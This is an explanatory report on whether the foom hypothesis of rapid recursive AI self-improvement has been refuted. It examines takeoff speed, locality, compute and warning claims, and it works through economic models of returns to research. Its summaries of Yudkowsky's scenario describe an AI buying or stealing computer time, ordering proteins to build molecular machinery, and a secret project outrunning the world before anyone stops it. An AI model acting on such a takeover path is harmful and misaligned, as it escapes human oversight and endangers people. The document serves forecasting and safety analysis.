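# Has the foom hypothesis of rapid AI self-improvement been falsified, or only its strong form weakened?

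## What is the foom hypothesis, and where did it come from?

The foom hypothesis is the idea that an AI able to do AI research could help make a better AI, which would help make a still better one, so that progress suddenly becomes very fast. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the very fast rise is called "foom" informally and an intelligence explosion in more formal writing. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and it may be fast or slow, sudden or gradual. The idea dates from 1965, but it got its mechanism and nickname in the 2000s, when its best-known advocate was thinking of a program that edits its own code. AI developers in 2026 build something rather different, and much of the disagreement over whether the hypothesis has failed comes from that change.

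### Good's argument

The argument comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was in favour of the thing: in his opening sentence he makes human survival depend on building such a machine early. Laid out as premises and conclusion, his reasoning runs like this:

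1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord starts *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) from the point that it needs an iteration Good left implicit, in which the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. If we grant the iteration, the first machine is better at design than the people who designed it, so it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This gives an endless line of improving machines, but the rate of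 improvement need not rise. If the second machine were 50 percent better than the first, and each later step added half as much as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever without reaching twice the first one's level. The steps might also take longer and longer.

The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can then design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers on this point and treats the matter as an open problem.

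The philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at a steady 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. An intelligence explosion therefore seems to require growth whose percentage rate keeps rising through several tenfold increases. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that anyone has justified this assumption. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite world population by 2026.

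### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program

Good did not explain how a machine would improve its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed a mechanism in the form of a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite its own source code. Ord also credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. The wish for software that improves itself is older, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces it to the beginnings of computer science.

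Yudkowsky explained why self-improvement should matter so much in a series of 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He first distinguishes the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies while its own rules hardly changed, apart from rare events such as the evolution of sex. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but their brains have the same design as those of the first farmers. In both cases, there is a protected level that nothing rewrites. A program that could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with would have no such level.

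Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles any other programming job, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it finds a better one, it can install it and become a more capable programmer for the next problem, which may be another part of its own design.

Some programs that work on themselves don't qualify. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings on the second. By Yudkowsky's rough arithmetic, the total gain rises from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and stops at 25. The compiler does the same job faster but gets hardly any better at inventing improvements.

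Yudkowsky illustrates recursive self-improvement with a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes it at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If its speed rose in proportion to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve. Economies also grow exponentially, so exponential growth alone does not imply foom. Yudkowsky expected an AI's curve to stay flat below some threshold of ability and go "FOOM" above it. He thought steady improvement at a human pace, between those two extremes, would require an unlikely coincidence.

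In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recast the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses what it has to improve itself. Low returns would make the process fizzle out, moderate returns would make the economy grow faster but still gradually, and high returns would produce an explosion. He expected an explosion. One of his reasons was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to require exponentially more effort. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, and natural selection is an odd guide to the difficulty of software engineering. In his explosion scenario, no step has to wait for a new chip factory. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time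 on vastly more computers. By the time those gains run out, it can design proteins, order them from commercial laboratories by email and use them to build molecular machinery.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that his view of optimisation was strong enough only for "loose, qualitative conclusions". He might say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should fall by half. This is hard to reconcile with predicting a takeoff in hours or days, because reasoning too imprecise to predict that halving is also too imprecise to favour days over months.

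### The word, and Bostrom's ratio

"Foom" is a sound effect, roughly the noise of gas catching fire. It became associated with AI in November 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, titled a post "AI Go Foom" in which he summarised Yudkowsky's view so that he could reply to it. In Hanson's summary, a single computer might go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would rise to overwhelming power suddenly and without warning at less than 1 percent. The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky's book defines foom more loosely, to mean only that generally intelligent AIs improve their own capabilities "very quickly". People still use the word both ways, and evidence that refutes the first version may not weaken the second.

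The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort a given improvement takes. While people supply the effort, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in intelligence increases optimisation power, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

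The fraction is useful bookkeeping, but it would fit any history of AI given a suitable value for recalcitrance, which nobody can measure directly. The forecasts come from the assumptions added to it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days and moderate if it took months or years, and he argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely. In his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, by which point the model must have stopped describing anything real.

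### How developers build a model now

Yudkowsky imagined a program written as text that a clever enough reader could improve line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, instead consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers, called parameters, which hold nearly all of its ability. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters, and researchers can so far interpret only fragments of what they do.

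In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining a leading model keeps tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Staff gather and clean the text, write the code that spreads the work over the chips, and deal with whatever breaks.

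Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts mathematics problems, programming jobs and other tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. People devise the tasks and the checkers. Long tasks take a lot of computation because the chips have to generate every attempt as well as run the training on it.

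The work that most resembles ordinary science goes on around both stages. A researcher has an idea, such as a new arrangement of the network or a different mixture of data, tries it on small models, and applies it to larger ones if the results hold up. Many ideas fail. Those that succeed raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power required to train a model to a given capability. A method that reaches the same capability with half the computing power doubles algorithmic efficiency.

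Computing power, or compute, has several uses. Training compute produces the final model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or the developer's own staff. The same chips can often do any of this work, so a developer that runs more AI researchers on them may have fewer chips left for the experiments those researchers propose.

AI can help with nearly every step of AI development. Ord's early examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for adjusting the parameters during training, and one that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the chips' time. More recent systems help write the code for new models and run experiments to improve them. A model can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the answers.

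In all of these cases, the model doing the work stays unchanged, and most of the benefit goes to the next model once somebody has trained it. "Self-improvement" has therefore come to mean mainly that AI helps build its successor, rather than that it rewrites itself. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include self-editing, building a new system, loops in which humans still do almost all of the work, and loops that soon fizzle out. Other writers reserve it for AI that does the whole job unaided. By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but that is almost no evidence for or against foom.

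Self-improvement is also slower when it requires training a successor. The AI Yudkowsky described could reinvest its gains almost at once, whereas a developer has to wait for experiments and then for a training run. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and he thinks modellers have neglected it. But some gains can take effect within days, such as better instructions for an existing model, better tools around it, or code that runs it more efficiently.

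### Two yardsticks

Calling progress fast or slow requires a scale, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Two substitutes are very common in the current debate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into a single score per model. A statistical procedure estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, much as an examiner could rank pupils who sat different papers if enough of them had some papers in common. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, which no single test could do because strong models get everything right on the old tests and weak models get nothing right on the new ones. But the points have no natural size, so a gain of ten points does not mean a model is ten percent more intelligent, and a straight line on the index could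 hide a speed-up in something that matters more. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks, which favour questions with checkable answers and which developers can train towards.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success against the human time to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time in a stricter version. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it could stand in for an employee for that long, because the tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than most jobs. Once a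 model completes nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, METR can give little more than a lower bound on its horizon, which makes the method less useful for detecting a sudden rise.

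## What exactly do the strong and the core versions claim, and what would refute each?

The looser and stricter uses of "foom" can be split further into seven claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. This division is the report's own, and few of the writers discussed below hold every part of either version.

Four claims make up the strong version:

- S1, speed: the takeoff lasts hours to weeks.
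- S2, locality: it happens inside one small project, whose system outruns the rest of the world.
- S3, little compute: the project gets there with modest computing power, far less than a large AI developer owns.
- S4, little warning: earlier AI has had little economic effect, so the takeoff arrives in a world that looks much as it did the year before.

Three make up the core version:

- C1, uplift: AI speeds up AI research. (Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it.)
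- C2, self-sustaining acceleration: the loop can reach a point where progress keeps getting faster with no growth in compute, human researchers or other outside inputs.
- C3, compression: AI doing AI research can squeeze years of AI progress into months.

The strong version is true only if all four of its parts are, so refuting any one part refutes it, though the other three may still be true. The core version claims less, and the word "can" in C2 and C3 makes it harder to refute.

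### Who held which claim

Yudkowsky came closest to holding the whole strong version, but he held some parts much more firmly than others. In the 2008 debate he defined a fast rise as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but elsewhere in the debate he was less strict. *What I Think, If Not Why*, his list of beliefs from December 2008, measures time in serial operations, the steps that a processor must take one after another. At two billion steps a second, a processor completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky called that whole range a narrow window, and he thought an AI's top speed would probably seem fast to a human. But he added that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff, and that two years would do.

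Hanson replied in the comments that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". He could therefore give up S1 and keep his conclusion, so long as the project stayed ahead and nobody stopped it. Evidence against a takeoff of days would not, by itself, have weakened his position much.

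He was more tentative about compute. In *Hard Takeoff*, another of his posts from that month, he only suspected that a midsize cluster of computers could think at a high level much faster than a human. Brain cells fire about a hundred times a second at best, so the brain has to do in parallel what a computer could do quickly in sequence. He also didn't expect the AI to stay small. He imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, until stolen or rented machines set off an intelligence explosion. In this version, S3 applies to the start of the takeoff but perhaps not to anything after it.

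The same post fits poorly with S4. Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. One commenter pointed out that if the explosion had to wait for that, people might get years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky did think a cascade might start earlier, but the objection is fair, because an AI would presumably do other useful things before it could rewrite a textbook.

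According to Kaj Sotala's summary at the end of the debate book, Yudkowsky's analysis allowed for researchers pushing an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it lacked the insight to push itself, although he thought this less likely than a cascade. It ruled out researchers continuing this way past the level of a very smart human and into the mildly superhuman without an explosion. His view is therefore consistent with years of steady progress below human level, but steady progress well beyond that level would contradict it.

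Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to the safety of future AI, comes closest to a current defence of the strong version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He describes the classic scenario as a small team using very little compute to take an unprepared world by surprise within days, weeks or perhaps months, and he reports that many of his colleagues consider it "already falsified". His own version has a longer upper limit, allowing zero to two years for AI to go from seeming irrelevant to outthinking humans in essentially every field. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, which is a bolder claim about compute than Yudkowsky made. He expects the result to arrive before its developers have got much beyond testing or sold anything.

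Yet Byrnes does not think the takeoff needs recursive self-improvement. He expects somebody to discover a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, after which perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of ordinary research would complete the takeoff. He argues that the critical stage would already be over by the time such an AI could do excellent AI research. If he is right, all four parts of the strong version could come true, or nearly so, even though the feedback loop that gave the hypothesis its name contributed very little.

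Hanson is known as the hypothesis's chief critic, but he accepted more of it than that suggests. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street, he said it was quite likely that machine intelligence would make the world economy grow much faster. He denied that one computer in a basement, hardly better than those in other basements, could outgrow everybody else within weeks. His precedents were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He said growth became a hundred or more times faster after each, but the first movers gained less each time. Early humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbours copying them. Edinburgh had an early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, partly because it needed to trade with the rest of northern Europe.

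Yudkowsky answered that AI projects did not trade much, but rewrote their own code and used little of what other projects had learned. He conceded that the point was important when he replied to another of Hanson's examples, about a company with self-improving tools. If a project creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. Locality therefore depends on how much of a leading project's progress is its own, which outsiders can partly observe.

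Later critics concentrated on S4. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the gradual view in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Byrnes quotes the prediction that became the usual test of this view, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is gradual only by comparison with foom, since world output takes more than twenty years to double at 3 percent annual growth. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

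Economists have given the core version its most careful statement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define their terms without using "recursive self-improvement", because people use the phrase inconsistently, and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead. They find plenty of signs that AI already contributes to AI research (C1). Their rough calculation suggests that this feedback loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration (C2), but they do not rule one out in the near future, and they think it could compress generations of AI progress into short periods (C3).

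### How the claims come apart

A takeoff could be fast without being local. Hanson, for example, describes a whole economy speeding up together, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper has a separate heading for "local versus distributed" explosions. A takeoff could also be fast and use enormous amounts of compute. Byrnes contrasts his own view, in which crossing the gap takes at most 30 person-years of research, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the world changes radically within months but crossing the gap takes the equivalent of millions of person-years. And a fast takeoff could follow years of obvious warning, if AI first transformed the economy and only later learned to do research without help.

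C1 can hold while C2 fails. Each generation of AI might add less to the speed of research than the one before, like the successive passes of Yudkowsky's compiler. AI would then speed up AI research, but only towards a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out, in reply to Good, that even full automation would not guarantee an acceleration. The next section gives the exact threshold.

C3 can also hold while C2 fails, which people notice less often. If automation made progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, five years of progress would fit into six months without self-sustaining acceleration. This would still be recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense of the term. Anyone planning for the next few years might care far more about the size of the speedup than about whether it keeps growing.

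The reverse case is a short burst. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can greatly improve one but not the other. As the compute needed for the first process falls towards zero, the total falls from 100 units to 50. Progress may accelerate on the way, but overall efficiency can at most double, and then it stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. C2 would hold for a while during a growth spurt, but the room for improvement would be too small to bring about C3.

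They also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. AI might rapidly improve at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and those skills may be enough to keep the loop going. Skills that are harder to score could lag far behind. Years of progress on programming benchmarks would then happen within months, while people running a hospital or a factory might notice little change. C3 as stated here is about AI capabilities in general, so a burst confined to code would support it only in part. That the rest of the economy would also speed up is a further claim.

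Neither version requires intelligence to become infinite, as it does at 18 months in Bostrom's model. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of that kind, but Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects it to happen in reality. A critic who appeals to limits on growth therefore has to argue that the limit is close, because the mere existence of a limit doesn't refute C2 or C3.

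### Why the absence of an explosion shows so little

C2 and C3 are claims about what would happen if AI did most of the work of AI research, so the lack of an intelligence explosion while humans still direct and check the research does not refute either. Similarly, ten years of bicycles safely crossing a bridge would not refute an engineer's warning that it will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry.

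Evidence can bear on these claims before anyone runs the full test, because researchers can examine the parts of the loop separately: how much a better model adds to research, how much extra research improves the algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve the next model. If one of these links turns out to be weak, C2 becomes less probable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added about 9 percent to research productivity, and that a self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15 percent. They base the 9 percent on a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, and they consider that uplift very likely too high.

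That is evidence against an acceleration now, but much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, because the paper predicts that the figure will rise as models improve and reports almost no direct evidence on this link. A measurement made while people do much of the research may also be a poor guide to a laboratory where they do very little.

The condition needs a precise definition, or its defenders can change it whenever they like. Cunningham and colleagues offer a usable one, defining "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can by itself make technical improvements that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A developer whose AI passes that point might still have humans do the research, out of caution or because the law requires it. C2 and C3 would then remain untested for reasons unrelated to whether they are true.

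Yudkowsky's speed claim was also conditional, since he tied the real explosion to AI that could do AI theory. Other parts of the strong version can be tested sooner. S4 is about the years before the takeoff, so anyone can check it against today's economy. S2 can also be partly tested in advance, because outsiders can see how close together the leading projects are and how freely they borrow from one another. The strong version can therefore fail while most of the core version remains untested.

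Some of this does not count against Byrnes's version, because he expects a different kind of algorithm. The huge number of chips that language models use is therefore not evidence of how much compute his system would need. His position is consistent, but it also means that most of the evidence available today cannot test his version, so its survival so far does little to support it. He does make other predictions that can be tested. He predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, and that the world will find out "quite soon" whether such models can reach superintelligence. If they did, his reason for expecting a sudden takeoff from some other kind of AI would be much weaker.

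### Is the hypothesis unfalsifiable?

If no number of years without an explosion can refute the core version, its believers can answer "not yet" forever. Sceptics can fairly object to this when believers leave the condition vague. The objection is much weaker if people decide in advance what AI must be able to do, how long to wait after that, and which result would count as failure. The periods and multiples in the table below are judgements, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

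| Claim | An observation that would count against it | An observation that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| S1: takeoff in hours to weeks | AI matches the best human AI researchers, and a year later it is still not far above humans in most fields | AI goes from that level to far above humans in most fields within a few weeks |
| S2: one small project outruns the world | Several developers reach human level within months of one another and stay close during the takeoff | One small project pulls away from all its rivals, mostly through methods of its own |
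| S3: little compute | The first AI able to do most AI research needs more chips than any small project could afford | A small group trains a human-level system on a single machine or a modest cluster |
| S4: little economic effect and little warning | AI that still falls short of human researchers visibly changes national output, jobs or investment | A takeoff begins while AI still has little visible effect on any of these |
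| C1: AI speeds up AI research | In controlled trials, research teams with good AI tools make no more progress than teams without them | In the same trials, teams with AI reach the same improvements in much less time |
| C2: the loop can sustain its own acceleration | AI does most AI research at several developers, yet the part of progress that does not come from extra chips or people slows down each year | Under the same conditions, that part of progress speeds up year after year |
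| C3: years of progress in months | AI does most AI research at several developers for two years, and progress stays below twice its earlier pace | Gains as large as those of the previous three years arrive within six months, and well beyond programming |

S4 could fail long before Christiano's prediction came true, because an economy can change visibly and a government can become alarmed without output doubling in four years.

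The tests of C2 and C3 require several developers because a single failure would have too many possible explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a badly run laboratory. Even several failures would not completely rule out a claim that something "can" happen, but its defenders would then have to explain what was missing.

C2 will also be hard to test cleanly, because progress could speed up simply because developers have more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, so researchers would have to estimate how much of the progress came from hardware and subtract it. That requires figures that the companies mostly keep private. Among the biggest gaps, Cunningham and colleagues list how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how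 research spending is divided between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without such figures, C2 could come true inside a company and outsiders would be unable to settle whether it had.

A claim is refuted if something like the observation in the middle column has occurred, weakened if other evidence has made it less probable, and untested if the conditions for a fair test do not yet exist. A conditional claim can be both weakened and untested, because evidence can make it less probable before those conditions exist.

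Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim deserves low credence until someone produces strong evidence for it, even if nobody has ruled it out. By that standard, the strong version needs the most evidence, because its four bold parts must all be true together. How much evidence the core version needs depends on how one interprets it. Thorstad is attacking the idea of machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he quotes Chalmers's comparison with the distance between the cleverest human and a mouse. Five years of ordinary AI progress in six months would be startling but far less extreme than that, and Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims that he thinks "merit serious consideration".

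## When does the loop speed up, and when does it fizzle out?

We can't use Bostrom's fraction to settle claim C2, that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, because nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. Charles Jones's 1995 economic model of innovation is more useful here. It splits recalcitrance into two parts, and researchers can estimate the ratio between them from past progress. That ratio expresses Good's missing premise as a number, though the estimates so far are rather imprecise.

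### The growth equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for the research effort that goes into raising it. In Jones's model,

growth of A = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to think about:

percentage growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually allow for a lower value, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds progress up by only about 40 percent.

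The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling a field's efficiency halves its percentage growth rate, unless research effort increases. With constant effort, growth always slows. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so a sustained one-percent rise in research effort supports a rise of λ/β percent in efficiency. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, r. When r is 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples efficiency.

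Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, so R can be replaced by A in the equation:

percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress "fizzles out" in the sense that the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, but A keeps growing without a ceiling.

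The step from efficiency to research effort involves two simplifications. The first is to treat training and running a model as if they become more efficient together. Algorithmic efficiency is about the compute needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one, and the two may not fall together. The second is that the developer gets more AI researchers, but none of them gets cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence.

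### A worked example

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6 | 9.1 |
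| Fifth | 3.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| All five | about 23 | 30 | about 40 |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The acceleration is self-sustaining, but it is hardly a foom. After five doublings, which take almost two years, the algorithms are 32 times as efficient, but the pace has only doubled. The three cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. By the end of the second doubling, they have taken roughly 11, 12 and 13 months, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

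Setting β = 1 simplifies the arithmetic but makes acceleration look slightly stronger. An r of 1.2 then requires λ = 1.2, which means researchers working in parallel would have to speed one another up. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but five doublings take 24 months. The rate of acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β, which r alone does not determine. In *GATE*, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) get their default β of 0.32 by dividing a λ of 0.4 by an r of 1.25. That r is higher than in the example, but the gap is only 0.08, so each doubling takes about 95 percent as long as the last and five take 27 months.

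There is a limit to how much a higher r can speed up the loop. As long as λ is no more than 1 and β is positive, each doubling takes more than half as long as the previous one. Starting from a six-month doubling, five doublings therefore take at least eleven and a half months, however high r is. The simple model can't turn a six-month doubling into the takeoff of weeks that claim S1 requires. That would require either a very short first doubling, because AI labour multiplied research effort as soon as it took over, or better AI that raised research effort more than in proportion to its efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, accordingly treat the initial speed-up as a separate parameter from r.

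### What past progress suggests about r

Over a period when efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimating it is simple in principle, but it is hard to decide what to count toward each.

The evidence from outside AI mainly concerns β. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others as evidence that steady technical progress needs ever more research. That work covers industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This evidence makes it very unlikely that better technology would speed up its own improvement with a fixed number of researchers. But r could still be above 1, because the number of artificial researchers grows in a software intelligence explosion.

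The best-known source for software is *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), but later papers cite different figures from it. *GATE* summarises its findings as a return of about 1.25 across several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes only the chess result, 0.83. He lists it alongside his own estimate and others from 2025 by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

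| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

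Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges span 1. Some rows also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others. The only central value below 1 is for chess. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but so may computer vision.

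Tadepalli's estimate shows how fragile such figures are. He calculates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold, and staff at leading laboratories by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. But the 0.92 pools four estimates that differ widely. His preferred one uses the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It implies that efficiency more than triples every year, which on its own would put r near 1.4. Another counts only the improvements that do not depend on training at larger scale. It gives about 9 percent a year, which on its own would put r near 0.1.

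Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a number of equally useful copies. If enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model sets two conditions for the loop to speed up. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. Each condition has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1.

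He estimates the second return from METR's time horizons and from how long METR's tasks take people, and gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When he drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges he considered plausible, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose and on data from a time when people did most of the research. His finding about where the uncertainty comes from is more useful. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

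### How much does a better model add to research?

The simple condition, r above 1, assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with one that can also apply while people and AI work together. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

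Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The product of the last two terms is the percentage rise in research effort when efficiency rises by 1%. In the simple model that product was exactly 1, so only r mattered.

To quantify the condition, the economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each point as a fixed proportional step. For efficiency growth, they use a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Since efficiency and effort then grow at the same rate, the return to research is 1.

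The effect of efficiency on capability is estimated from how index scores rise with training compute across many models. Tripling compute adds about 7 points. If capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, tripling efficiency should also add about 7 points.

With a return of 1, research effort must triple when efficiency triples to keep up the pace. The 7 points gained must therefore triple research effort, so each point must raise it by 15 percent or slightly more. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

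The estimate of 9 percent per point uses February 2025 as its baseline, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen successive rises of 9 percent multiply to roughly four. This matches the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves in a later survey, published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

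A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would therefore now bring a little under 0.6 percent more research effort, when the loop needs at least 1 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because research also depends on experiments that faster engineering does not speed up. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Not all of those workers were doing AI research, but their answers show how much the estimate depends on who is surveyed.

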